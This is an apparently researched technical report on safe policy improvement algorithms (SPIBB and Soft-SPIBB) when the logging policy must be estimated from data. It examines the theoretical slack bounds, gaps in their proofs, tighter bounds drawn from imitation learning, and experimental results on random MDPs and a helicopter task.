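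Simão and colleagues say the extra term is to be expected. If some setting could remove it, one could take an empty dataset, assume that an optimal policy had generated it, and expect a safe improvement over that policy, since no record would contradict the assumption. But from an empty dataset, SPIBB can only return the uniform default, and choosing treatments at random is worse than choosing the best ones. The theorem avoids this contradiction because the extra term grows without limit as $N$ approaches zero.

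The argument is convincing, but it shows only that the slack must depend on the amount of data. It would equally support a term a thousand times smaller, provided that term also grew without limit as the amount of data approached zero.

In the theorem, the amount of data $N$ is the number of trajectories, not the number of recorded decisions. If a hospital records the treatment of two patients every minute for two weeks, it has 40,320 records, but $N$ is 2. Simão and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the states a trajectory visits depend on what happened earlier in it. If one of the two patients develops kidney failure in the first hour, about half of the records describe the treatment of kidney failure, even if only one patient in 100 ever develops it. In the proof, a trajectory's share of time in a set lies between 0 and 1 however long the trajectory is, so a patient with ten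 records can shift the average as much as a patient with ten thousand.

### Two terms that grow differently

For comparison, this is the slack that Laroche and colleagues prove for SPIBB with a known baseline:

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} - \big(\hat\rho(\pi) - \hat\rho(\pi_b)\big)$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is performance in the estimated MDP. The square root bounds the error in the transition probabilities of any pair with at least $N_\wedge$ observations. Multiplying it by $2V_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ bounds the error in $\hat\rho$ for any policy that obeys the copying rule. The factor becomes 4 because the proof includes this error for both the new policy and the baseline. The formula then subtracts the improvement that the new policy achieves in the estimated MDP. When the program uses $\hat\pi_b$, that policy also replaces $\pi_b$ in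 the formula, so the program can compute the whole slack without the doctors' probabilities.

Both terms grow with the square root of the number of states, but the baseline-estimation term grows much faster with the number of actions. SPIBB's proof considers one state-action pair at a time and takes a union over sets of possible next states, of which there are $2^{|S|}$, so the number of actions enters only as a factor inside the logarithm. The lemma for the estimated baseline takes a union over sets of state-action pairs, so $|A|$ appears in the exponent and the term grows with $\sqrt{|A|}$. With 50 states and $\delta = \delta' = 0.05$, going from four treatments to the 25 dose combinations in the sepsis data raises SPIBB's term by 2% and multiplies the baseline-estimation term by about 2.5. Simão and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause problems in some applications.

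The comparison is more favorable as the horizon grows. A common convention treats $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ as the number of decisions that matter, which is 20 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the baseline-estimation term five times as large if the number of patients stays the same. If the number of recorded decisions stays the same instead, longer stays mean fewer patients, and the term grows by a factor of $5^{3/2}$, or about 11. SPIBB's own term grows by a factor of 5 if the largest possible return stays fixed and by 25 if it grows in proportion to $H$. The Soft-SPIBB bound grows with $H^3$, so it would increase by a factor of 125.

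### The numbers

Simão and colleagues ran their finite experiments on randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, four actions and between 10 and 2,000 trajectories. With $\delta' = 0.05$, the numerator under the square root is $600 + 12 = 612$, and the baseline-estimation term is

$$\frac{R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot 2\sqrt{\frac{306}{N}}$$

The second column of the table gives it as a share of $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, the largest discounted return that rewards of size $R_{max}$ could produce. The third column converts it into actual returns for these MDPs. They give a single reward of 1, for reaching the goal, so no return exceeds 1, while $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ is 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

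| Trajectories | Share of $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ | Slack in actual returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 | 221 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 70 |
| 1,224 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 0.78 | 15.6 |
| 122,000 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 490,000 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 49 million | 0.005 | 0.1 |

If rewards are never negative, two policies can differ by at most 1 on the scale of the second column. With fewer than 1,224 trajectories, the term alone exceeds 1, so the bound allows even the maximum loss. With 2,000 trajectories, the term alone allows a loss of up to 78% of the maximum, and reducing that to 10% takes about 122,000 trajectories.

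The problem is much worse in the random MDPs, where the slack at 2,000 trajectories is 15.6 but the largest possible loss is 1. The main reason is that the step from occupancy to performance allows for a reward of $R_{max}$ at every decision, although these MDPs give it only once. In these MDPs, the term becomes informative only above about 490,000 trajectories.

Accepting less confidence barely reduces the term, because 600 of the 612 come from the number of states and actions. Raising $\delta'$ to 0.5, which makes the guarantee worthless, lowers the term by less than 1%. Increasing confidence also has little effect, since lowering $\delta'$ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the share at 2,000 trajectories only from 0.78 to 0.81.

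SPIBB's own term is larger still. With a threshold of 7 and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is 43.6, and

$$\frac{4V_{max}}{0.05}\sqrt{\frac{2}{7}\cdot 43.6} \approx 80 \times 3.53\,V_{max} \approx 282\,V_{max}$$

The 3.53 is meant to be an upper bound on the summed absolute difference between the true and estimated transition probabilities of a state-action pair. That difference cannot exceed 2, so at this threshold the bound gives no information about the transitions. The bound drops below 2 only when the threshold reaches 22, and the whole term is then still about 159 times $V_{max}$. Reducing the term to $V_{max}$ would require a threshold of about 559,000 observations, and reducing it to a tenth of $V_{max}$ would require about 56 million.

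Since $V_{max}$ is 1 in the random MDPs, the two terms are directly comparable. With 2,000 trajectories, SPIBB's term contributes 282 to the slack, and estimating the baseline adds 15.6, or about 6% more. The formula subtracts an estimated improvement of at most 1, and the worst possible loss is also 1, so SPIBB's term alone makes the guarantee empty. Even with only 10 trajectories, the baseline-estimation term is 221, still smaller than SPIBB's.

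Copying $\hat\pi_b$ everywhere would eliminate SPIBB's term, but the 15.6 would remain. At these dataset sizes, the theorem can't even guarantee that a policy trained only to imitate the logging policy performs about as well as the logging policy.

Laroche and colleagues claim some practical relevance for their bound. In similar random MDPs with a very good baseline, they describe a loss of half the distance between the baseline and the optimum as predicted by the theory. But at the threshold of 10 they used there, the error term is about 236, so the bound permits every possible loss and hardly predicts this one.

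### Better bounds for SPIBB's own term

Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 in their proof is unnecessary, which would reduce the 282 to 141. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, tighten the bound in a different way. They rewrite the MDP so that every state-action pair has at most two possible next states. A treatment with four possible outcomes becomes a chain of yes-or-no questions: did the first outcome occur, and if not, did the second, and so on. The chain leaves the performance of every policy unchanged, and it exists only in the proof, so the algorithm itself stays the same. With two outcomes per step, the factor $2^{|S|}$ disappears from the logarithm:

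$$\frac{4V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}}$$

For 50 states, four actions and a threshold of 7, this is about 169 times $V_{max}$. A second version computes an interval for each yes-or-no probability from the beta distribution and gives just under 80 times $V_{max}$. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* still called this version the best known bound in 2025. It doesn't fall further because, with only seven observations, the interval for a single probability covers roughly 97% of the range from 0 to 1 at the confidence required for every pair at once.

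These improvements don't affect the baseline-estimation term, so it matters more by comparison. It is larger than the beta version for datasets of fewer than about 80 trajectories. At 2,000 trajectories it is again much smaller, 15.6 compared with nearly 80.

SPIBB's guarantee is meaningful only with observation counts that are too large to collect in practice. Wienhöft and colleagues calculate that, even with their tighter bounds, an MDP with 100 states and four actions needs more than 10 million observations per state-action pair to achieve a slack of 0.1 with 90% confidence when returns are at most 1. The original formula requires about 100 million. They call such numbers infeasible, and in 2026 Galesloot and colleagues still describe the required counts as prohibitively large. Researchers therefore treat the threshold as a tuning parameter, usually set it far below what the theory requires,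 and test the safety of the resulting policies experimentally.

For medical datasets, the baseline-estimation term alone is a problem. The arthritis records from the previous section cover 1,565 patients and eight treatment options. If each patient counts as one trajectory and $\delta'$ is 0.05, the term is 1.24 times $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ with 50 states and 0.57 times with ten. Even with a single state, which ignores every difference between patients, it is 0.21 times $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$.

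## Is the bound fully proved, and can it be tightened?

The bound is not fully proved. Simão and colleagues justify two steps of the proof only in words, and both arguments are incomplete. Results from imitation learning can replace the second step, and they also make the baseline-estimation term about 20 times smaller in the random MDPs. The first step is harder to replace, but a modified version of Soft-SPIBB does not need it. No published paper seems to have examined these two steps, so the objections and small examples in the next two subsections are original reasoning, not established results.

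### Treating the estimate as the logging policy

The first step applies SPIBB's guarantee to $\hat\pi_b$, on the grounds that the records are more likely under $\hat\pi_b$ than under the doctors' policy. But the guarantee requires a baseline chosen before the data are collected. For data generated by such a baseline, the probability of getting a dataset that leads to a bad new policy is at most $\delta$. The estimate $\hat\pi_b$ changes with the dataset, and the records' high likelihood under it doesn't rule out that they are one of the bad datasets.

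In the hospital example, the chance that 20 patients match the doctors' probabilities exactly (nine get A, eight B, two C and one D) is about 2%. This gives a guarantee, with 98% confidence, that the records will not match the doctors' policy exactly. The same guarantee fails on every dataset if $\hat\pi_b$ replaces the doctors' policy, because $\hat\pi_b$ always matches the records exactly. So a guarantee can hold for every fixed policy and still fail for the estimate. Whether SPIBB's guarantee fails in this way depends on how its proof uses the data.

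SPIBB is meant for cases where the transition estimates are not accurate for every state-action pair. The proof by Laroche and colleagues therefore uses longer steps, each running from one well-observed action to the next. It requires accurate estimates of where these steps end, and the data provide them only if the baseline generated the data. If the transition estimates were accurate for every pair, it wouldn't matter which policy had generated the data.

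Suppose a longer step brings patients into the state from the hospital example. Under the true policy, the step ends there with probability 0.85 (the doctors choose A or B) and otherwise continues with C or D. In the records, it ended there for 18 of 20 patients and continued with C for the other two. If the program copies $\hat\pi_b$, the longer steps it must estimate end there with probability 0.90 and continue with C with probability 0.10, as in the records. The only remaining error is in the estimate of what happens to patients after C.

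The doctors' choices don't distort that part, because once a doctor has chosen a treatment, the patient's response is a random draw from the true environment, whatever rule led to the choice. The estimate for C alone rests on two patients, but it has a weight of only 0.10, and the mix of all outcomes in this state averages over 20 patients. The guarantee should therefore carry over to $\hat\pi_b$ with little change for longer steps that include a single rare action.

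The dependence of $\hat\pi_b$ on the data helps here because it makes the action shares agree. Splitting the data, a common remedy for such dependence, would make things worse. If the program estimated the policy from half of the patients and trained on the other half, the shares would no longer match, and the doctors would still have chosen the actions in the training half.

A complete proof would also have to cover longer steps that pass through several states. The response to one treatment then affects which later choices are recorded and, if patients return to the same state, how many are recorded. This gap looks fixable, perhaps with a somewhat larger slack, but nobody seems to have fixed it.

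The original proof has a similar gap even when the baseline is known. It treats the longer steps computed from the estimated MDP as if they were averages of the recorded ones. With the doctors' true probabilities, the computed step ends in the example state with probability 0.85, while the recorded share is 0.90. The computed and recorded values agree when $\hat\pi_b$ is used instead, so in this respect the estimated policy fits the proof better than the true one.

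### The "positive correlation"

In the second step, Simão and colleagues reuse their concentration lemma for the distance between $\hat\pi_b$ and the records. They justify this by arguing that a "positive correlation" makes the distance smaller than it would be for a fresh dataset.

The lemma bounds the distance between a dataset and the policy that generated it, so it matters who generates the fresh dataset. The lemma would apply if $\hat\pi_b$ generated it, but the real records come from the doctors. If the doctors generated it, its average occupancy would be theirs, so its distance from $\hat\pi_b$ would include the gap between $\hat\pi_b$ and $\pi_b$. The proof is meant to bound that same gap, so the argument would be circular.

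The claim is right in the simplest case, where every patient is in the same state and gets one treatment. The occupancy of $\hat\pi_b$ is then the list of recorded shares, so the distance is zero.

With two stages it can be large. Suppose doctors choose between treatments A and B with equal probability. A stabilizes 80% of patients and B stabilizes 20%, and each patient then stays stable or critical for the rest of a long stay. On average, half of the doctors' patients become stable. In one unlucky dataset of 20 patients, 15 get A and nine of them become stable, while five get B and one becomes stable. Half of the recorded patients are therefore stable, which matches the average under the doctors' policy. But the fitted policy $\hat\pi_b$ gives A with probability 0.75, so on average it stabilizes $0.75 \cdot 0.8 + 0.25 \cdot 0.2 = 65\%$ of patients. For most of the stay, its share of stable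 patients is further from the recorded share than the true policy's is.

This dataset shows that fitting a policy to the records doesn't guarantee that its occupancy will be close to theirs, although one unlucky dataset doesn't refute a claim about probabilities. The dataset has too many patients on A and too few of them recovering. These two errors cancel in the records, but not when $\hat\pi_b$ is used to treat new patients.

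What remains to be shown is easier to state if each state includes the day of the stay. Following $\hat\pi_b$ in the estimated MDP then reproduces the records exactly. If the recorded shares are right for one day, the predicted share in state $s'$ on the next day is

$$\sum_{s,a} \frac{N(s)}{N}\cdot\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\cdot\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)} = \frac{N(s')}{N}$$

where the sum runs over the first day's states and $N$ is the number of patients. The distance in question is therefore the difference between running $\hat\pi_b$ in the real hospital and running it in the estimated MDP, and only errors in the transition estimates contribute to it.

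If every treatment has a fixed outcome, there are no such errors, so the distance is zero and the factor of 2 in the baseline-estimation term is unnecessary. If outcomes vary, a proof has to bound the transition errors along the paths that $\hat\pi_b$ takes. Adding the day to the state also increases the baseline-estimation term. For a 20-day stay, 50 states become 1,000, which makes the term about 4.5 times as large.

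### The Soft-SPIBB guarantee

Even a complete proof of both steps would guarantee no more safety than the underlying algorithm does, and the original Soft-SPIBB has no valid safety guarantee. Scholl and colleagues list the 2020 paper among those that repeat the incorrect safety claim.

They also tested the assumption behind the claim on random MDPs of the kind Simão and colleagues use, because their counterexample, in which one action leads to several equally likely end states, could seem contrived. For discount factors above 0.6, which include the 0.95 used in the experiments, they found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held at every state-action pair.

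Their repair adds a requirement to the budget on deviations. Let $\hat Q_D(s,a)$ be the average return that patients in the records went on to receive after action $a$ in state $s$. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

$$\sum_a \hat Q_D(s,a)\,\pi(a|s) \ge \sum_a \hat Q_D(s,a)\,\pi_b(a|s)$$

The new policy then does at most $\epsilon G_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the baseline with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $G_{max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. The proof uses recorded returns because Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average, applies to independent observations, and Scholl and colleagues didn't know how to apply it to values computed from the estimated MDP. The returns for each pair must therefore be independent, so two returns from the same patient's stay generally can't both count.

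The repaired guarantee is weak at practical settings. For the random MDPs, Scholl and colleagues chose the settings that performed best, $\epsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1$. With these settings, the theorem bounds the loss at 40 times $G_{max}$, and even this loose bound is only guaranteed to hold with probability at least zero. They conclude that useful bounds need huge amounts of data.

The repair has another advantage, which their paper doesn't discuss because it assumes a known baseline. If the algorithm uses $\hat\pi_b$ in both constraints, it can avoid the claim that $\hat\pi_b$ could have generated the data. The following extension is original reasoning. Write $d^\pi(s)$ for the discounted frequency with which the new policy visits state $s$. Then

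$$\rho(\pi) - \rho(\pi_b) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\big[\pi(a|s) - \hat\pi_b(a|s)\big] + \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\big[\hat\pi_b(a|s) - \pi_b(a|s)\big]$$

The first sum is at least $-\epsilon G_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ by the same proof as before. The doctors generated the returns, so the returns estimate $Q^{\pi_b}$ whichever policy the algorithm copies.

The second sum is the cost of estimating the baseline. In each state, it compares the average true value of the recorded choices with the average value of the doctors' policy. Treating the number of visits as fixed, Hoeffding's inequality bounds this difference for all visited states at once, with probability at least $1-\delta'$, by

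$$G_{max}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|S|/\delta')}{N(s)}}$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions. But the weights $d^\pi(s)$ come from the new policy, so the bound is loose if that policy often visits states with few records, and it gives no protection in states with none. With 50 states, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta' = 0.05$ and returns of at most 1, reducing the second part of the bound to 0.1 requires about 553,000 recorded visits to every state the new policy uses. SPIBB is a special case of Soft-SPIBB, so it could get the same kind of guarantee by adding the requirement on recorded returns.

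### Average loss and bad datasets

Imitation learning studies how well a policy fitted to an expert's actions performs compared with the expert. The expert doesn't have to be good, so the theory applies directly to $\hat\pi_b$, which is a clone of the doctors' policy $\pi_b$. The theory covers only the gap between $\hat\pi_b$ and $\pi_b$, so it can replace the second disputed step but not the first.

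Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analyze the count estimate in finite MDPs. For stays of $H$ decisions with rewards of at most 1 each, they show that the clone's average loss is at most of order

$$\frac{|S|H^2\log N}{N}$$

even if the expert chooses at random among several actions. No method can do better than order $|S|H^2/N$ in general, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask it questions during training.

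The rate contains no square root and does not depend on the number of actions because the count estimate is right on average in states that appear in the records. In the proof, the average loss comes only from trajectories that reach a state missing from the records. A rough calculation gives nearly the same rate. If patients reach a given state on a given day with probability $p$, the chance that the records lack it and a new patient reaches it is $p(1-p)^N$, which is at most about $0.37/N$. There are $|S|H$ combinations of state and day, and each can add at most $H$ to the loss when this happens, so the average loss is at most about $0.37|S|H^2/N$.

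Even when its average loss is small, the clone can do badly on some datasets. Suppose each patient gets one treatment and the true values of A, B, C and D are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The doctors' policy has a value of 0.61. The clone's value is the mean true value of the 20 recorded choices. Averaged over datasets, this is also 0.61, so the average loss is zero. But the clone's value varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.025, and in the worst 5% of datasets it falls short of the doctors' policy by about 0.04 or more. This shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt N$, much more slowly than $1/N$.

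The same example suggests that the $\sqrt{|A|}$ in the baseline-estimation term is an artifact of the proof, at least for single decisions. With 20 patients, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\delta' = 0.05$, the theorem's term is 1.55 for four treatments and 2.95 for 25. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the values of the 20 choices gives 0.27 in both cases. The theorem's proof bounds the whole occupancy, so its bound holds for every possible reward function at once, but the hospital needs a bound for only one.

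### A tighter bound from log-loss

For nearly all datasets rather than the average one, the most useful results come from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They study behavior cloning with the same negative log-likelihood as before, which they call log-loss. Minimizing it amounts to choosing the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most likely, because the environment's own probabilities are the same for every policy and drop out. They measure the remaining error with the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories $\tau$:

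$$D^2 = \sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi_b}(\tau)} - \sqrt{P_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\Big)^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the program chooses from a finite set of $|\Pi|$ policies that includes the doctors' policy. It requires no assumption about correlation. If returns lie between 0 and $R$, a standard inequality limits the loss to $R$ times $D$, so

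$$\rho(\pi_b) - \rho(\hat\pi_b) \le R\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

The length of the stay matters only if it changes $R$ or the number of candidate policies. In the random MDPs, $R$ is 1, while the corresponding factor in the 2020 theorem is $R_{max}/(1-\gamma) = 20$.

To compare the two numerically, suppose the doctors' probabilities are all multiples of 0.01 and the program considers only such policies. With four actions, each state has 176,851 possible sets of action probabilities, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 604 for 50 states. The table uses $\delta = \delta' = 0.05$, which gives 90% confidence for the 2020 term and 95% for the others. Its figures were calculated for this report from the published formulas.

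| Bound on the clone's loss | Slack at 2,000 trajectories | Trajectories for a slack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simão and colleagues | 15.6 | 49 million |
| Log-loss, probabilities in steps of 0.01 | 0.78 | 121,000 |
| Log-loss, deterministic policies only | 0.29 | 5,800 |

Almost all of the improvement in the second row comes from replacing 20 with 1. The shares are nearly equal, since the 2020 formula has 600 where this one has 604. The form of the 2020 bound therefore seems right, even though its second step isn't proved. However, the calculation applies to a policy chosen from a grid, not to the plain count estimate. Foster and colleagues also treat infinite sets of policies, which would cover the count estimate with different constants.

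The last row uses their faster rate for deterministic experts, $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, but this rate doesn't help SPIBB, which can improve only on a policy that takes different actions in the same state. If doctors always gave the same treatment in the same state, every alternative would have a count of zero and SPIBB would copy the doctors everywhere.

For experts whose choices do vary, Foster and colleagues replace $R$ in the leading term with a standard deviation $\sigma$, up to a constant. $\sigma^2$ is the sum, over the stay, of how much the expected return varies with the expert's random choices, and $\sigma$ never exceeds $R$. In the single-decision example, $\sigma$ is 0.11 although the values range from 0.2 to 0.7. If the doctors choose mostly among treatments of similar value, errors in estimating their policy have little effect on the expected return.

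In general, the slack in a 95% guarantee for the clone can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt N$. Foster and colleagues construct problems with three states, two actions and only two candidate policies in which any imitation method loses an amount of order $\sigma/\sqrt N$ with probability at least 1/8. They also note that the $1/N$ rate of Rajaraman and colleagues holds only on average. But imitation learning doesn't use rewards, and SPIBB does, so this limit may not apply to safe policy improvement as a whole.

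The tighter bound doesn't rescue the full guarantee, because SPIBB's own term in the random MDPs is still far larger than any possible loss.

### A confidence set around the clone

Instead of relying on a single estimate, a program could work with a set of policies that very probably includes the true one. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build such a set for their algorithm BRIDGE. It clones an expert from records and then improves the policy by asking which of two new trajectories is better. The set includes every policy whose Hellinger distance from the clone, computed with the estimated transitions, is at most

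$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}\left(1 + \sqrt{H\left(1 + \frac{2\alpha}{\gamma_{min}\sqrt N}\right)}\right)$$

where $\alpha = \sqrt{4|S|\log(2|A|/\delta)}$ and $\beta = \sqrt{4|S|^2|A|\log(2NH/\delta)}$. The first part covers errors in the cloned policy and the second covers errors in the transitions. The constant $\gamma_{min}$ is the smallest probability with which the expert uses any state-action pair on a given day, leaving out pairs it never uses.

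For safe policy improvement, one could require the new policy to beat every policy in this set, but at realistic sizes the set contains every policy. With 50 states, four actions, 20 decisions per stay, 2,000 trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is at least 135, while no two distributions can be more than $\sqrt 2$ apart. Rare treatments make the radius larger. If one patient in 100 reaches a state on a given day and doctors choose D there with probability 0.05, $\gamma_{min}$ is at most 0.0005 and the radius exceeds 4,000.

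The set also seems to cover only deterministic experts. Macuglia and colleagues allow random choices in their definition of a policy, but the $|S|\log|A|$ in $\alpha$ is the logarithm of the number of deterministic policies, and their experiments with finite MDPs use only deterministic ones. To cover doctors who choose different treatments for patients in the same state, that term would have to grow roughly with $|S||A|$, as it does in the other bounds on the whole policy.

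## What did the first experiments with an estimated baseline find?

Simão and colleagues tested SPIBB with an estimated baseline in two kinds of simulated environment. They knew the true logging policy in both, so they could also run SPIBB with that policy and compare the results. In small random MDPs, using the estimate made the trained policies slightly better on average, although the worst results were worse when there were few trajectories. In a helicopter simulation, using the estimate lowered performance fairly little with 10,000 recorded transitions. With 3,000, SPIBB with the estimate beat the logging policy only a little more than half the time.

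### Random MDPs

Each run generates a new random MDP of the size used in the earlier calculations, with 50 states, four actions and a single reward of 1 at the goal. An action can lead to at most four next states, and the goal is the state that is hardest to reach from the start. The run then generates a logging policy whose performance lies between that of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and that of a policy $\pi_u$ that picks actions uniformly at random:

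$$\rho(\pi_b) = \eta\,\rho(\pi^*) + (1-\eta)\,\rho(\pi_u)$$

Nadjahi and colleagues, who used the same generator a year earlier, explain that it computes the optimal action values, turns them into a policy that gives better actions more probability, and then shifts some of the probability at random. The published results use $\eta = 0.9$, so the logging policy is nearly optimal and hard to improve on. Simão and colleagues say that a weak logging policy, with $\eta = 0.1$, gave similar results, but they left those results out for lack of space.

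The logging policy produced between 10 and 2,000 trajectories, and every algorithm trained on them. SPIBB used a threshold of 7 and Soft-SPIBB a budget of 0.5, with both the true and the estimated baseline. Simão and colleagues searched for better settings for the estimated baseline but found no significant differences. They repeated each experiment 250,000 times, so any visible gap in their plots is statistically significant.

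Since every run has a different environment, they normalize the scores:

$$\bar\rho(\pi) = \frac{\rho(\pi) - \rho(\pi_b)}{\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi_b)}$$

The logging policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1. At $\eta = 0.9$ this scale magnifies losses, so a policy no better than random choice scores −9.

Without any optimization, the count estimate did slightly worse on average than the logging policy on small datasets, but it soon caught up as the datasets grew. With few trajectories, its 1%-quantile, the result that only the worst 1% of runs fall below, was much lower than the logging policy's. On the smallest datasets, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB with the estimated baseline had 1%-quantiles close to the estimate's, because they copy it almost everywhere. At around 100 trajectories, their 1%-quantiles were close to those they had with the true logging policy.

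Two competing methods that don't need the logging policy, basic RL and reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), had fairly high averages, but their 1%-quantiles were far below that of the plain count estimate. Basic RL is the unconstrained optimization that SPIBB was designed to replace. RaMDP lowers the reward of each recorded transition by a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, which discourages rare actions.

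The result at 100 trajectories is much better than the theory guarantees. With that many trajectories, the baseline-estimation term allows an extra loss of 70 in an environment where no policy can lose more than 1. The number 100 probably doesn't carry over to other problems, since a hospital, for example, has far more than 50 distinguishable states.

The 1%-quantile calls for caution as a measure of safety for two reasons. First, it doesn't measure how bad the worst 2,500 of the 250,000 runs were. Earlier SPIBB papers reported the 1%-CVaR, the average over the worst 1% of runs, which is never higher than the 1%-quantile. Second, it pools runs from different environments, while the guarantee concerns different datasets from the same environment. If the method failed on every dataset from one environment out of 200, the 1%-quantile could still look fine.

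### The helicopter task

In the second experiment, the state is a helicopter's position and velocity, both continuous. The helicopter starts in the lower left of a square region with a random velocity, and nine actions control its thrust in two dimensions. If it flies too fast, the episode ends with a reward of −1. If it leaves the region, the episode ends with a reward between −1 and 10, depending on how close it is to the upper right corner. In the earlier version of the task, Nadjahi and colleagues made the logging policy by training a neural network to predict action values and giving more probability to actions with higher predicted values.

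For each algorithm, Simão and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets of 3,000 transitions and 1,000 of 10,000 transitions. They estimated the logging policy once with pseudo-counts and once with a neural network. In the table, the improvement rate is the share of datasets on which the trained policy beat the logging policy's average performance. Double-DQN is a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm with no safety constraint, and RaMDP here is Double-DQN with the penalty added.

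| Method | Rate, 3,000 | Average, 3,000 | 1%-quantile, 3,000 | Rate, 10,000 | Average, 10,000 | 1%-quantile, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 49.9% | 2.27 | 2.18 | 49.9% | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Neural clone alone | 0.2% | 1.47 | 0.75 | 3.2% | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| Pseudo-count clone alone | 0.0% | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.0% | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| SPIBB, true policy | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
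| SPIBB, neural | 58.2% | 2.29 | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| SPIBB, pseudo-count | 51.4% | 2.23 | 1.21 | 93.0% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true policy | 99.0% | 2.99 | 2.31 | 100.0% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural | 76.0% | 2.48 | 1.71 | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB, pseudo-count | 78.5% | 2.66 | 1.51 | 98.0% | 3.45 | 2.09 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double-DQN | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

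The logging policy's rate is 49.9% because its measured performance varies slightly between evaluations. A perfect copy would also score about 50%, so that is the rate to compare the others with.

With 10,000 transitions, using the estimate made little difference to how often SPIBB succeeded. SPIBB failed to produce an improvement in 8 of the 1,000 datasets with the true policy and in 27 with the neural estimate. Soft-SPIBB failed in none with the true policy and in four with the estimate, a difference that could be due to chance. With 3,000 transitions, using the estimate instead of the true policy raised the number of failures from 72 to 418 for SPIBB and from 10 to 240 for Soft-SPIBB.

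A cloned policy almost never performs as well as the logging policy, so the optimization has to make up that loss before it can improve on the logging policy. Soft-SPIBB does this well. At 10,000 transitions, the pseudo-count clone scores 1.26, about one point below the logging policy, but Soft-SPIBB reaches 3.45 when it uses that clone as its baseline, less than 0.1 below its result with the true policy. Simão and colleagues conclude that Soft-SPIBB is much more robust to errors in the baseline.

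The neural clone outperforms the pseudo-count clone on its own, but Soft-SPIBB performs better on average with the pseudo-count clone at both sizes. However, its 1%-quantile is lower with that clone, so the neural estimate looks preferable for safety. Simão and colleagues don't explain the difference. The pseudo-count clone may err mainly by blending the actions of neighboring states, which Soft-SPIBB could correct where there are many neighbors.

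RaMDP is the strongest competitor at 10,000 transitions. Its average of 3.16 is higher than SPIBB's with either estimate, but its 1%-quantile is only 0.23, so its worst policies are very poor. At 3,000 transitions it does worse than either clone. Of the methods in this experiment, baseline bootstrapping with an estimate is the best when the logging policy is unknown and data are scarce.

### Is the loss small?

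The abstract of the 2020 paper reports "little loss of performance" compared with a known baseline. That is a fair description of the results on random MDPs and of Soft-SPIBB with 10,000 helicopter transitions, but not of the results on smaller helicopter datasets. The averages in the table understate the loss because most of each score is the 2.27 that the logging policy already achieves. The relevant measure of policy improvement is the gain over 2.27, and the next table gives the share of that gain that remains when an estimate replaces the true policy.

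| Algorithm and estimate | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, neural | 3% | 65% |
| SPIBB, pseudo-count | none (average below 2.27) | 45% |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural | 29% | 81% |
| Soft-SPIBB, pseudo-count | 54% | 93% |

With 3,000 transitions and the neural estimate, SPIBB loses almost all of the improvement. Simão and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the approach is limited when there are few trajectories. They also note that SPIBB with an estimate usually performs about as well as the logging policy on the small datasets, which is true of its average performance.

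But safe policy improvement is concerned with bad datasets, and the losses on those are large. With the neural estimate and 3,000 transitions, the worst 10% of SPIBB policies score 1.86 or less, at least 18% below the logging policy, and the worst 1% score at least 37% below it. The corresponding losses for Soft-SPIBB are 7% and 25%, so a user who accepts a slack of 7% would get a safe improvement from it with 90% confidence, but not with 99%. When Soft-SPIBB uses the true logging policy instead of the estimate, its 1%-quantile is above the logging policy's average score even with 3,000 transitions.

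At 10,000 transitions, Soft-SPIBB with the neural estimate is the only combination with an estimated baseline whose 1%-quantile is above 2.27.

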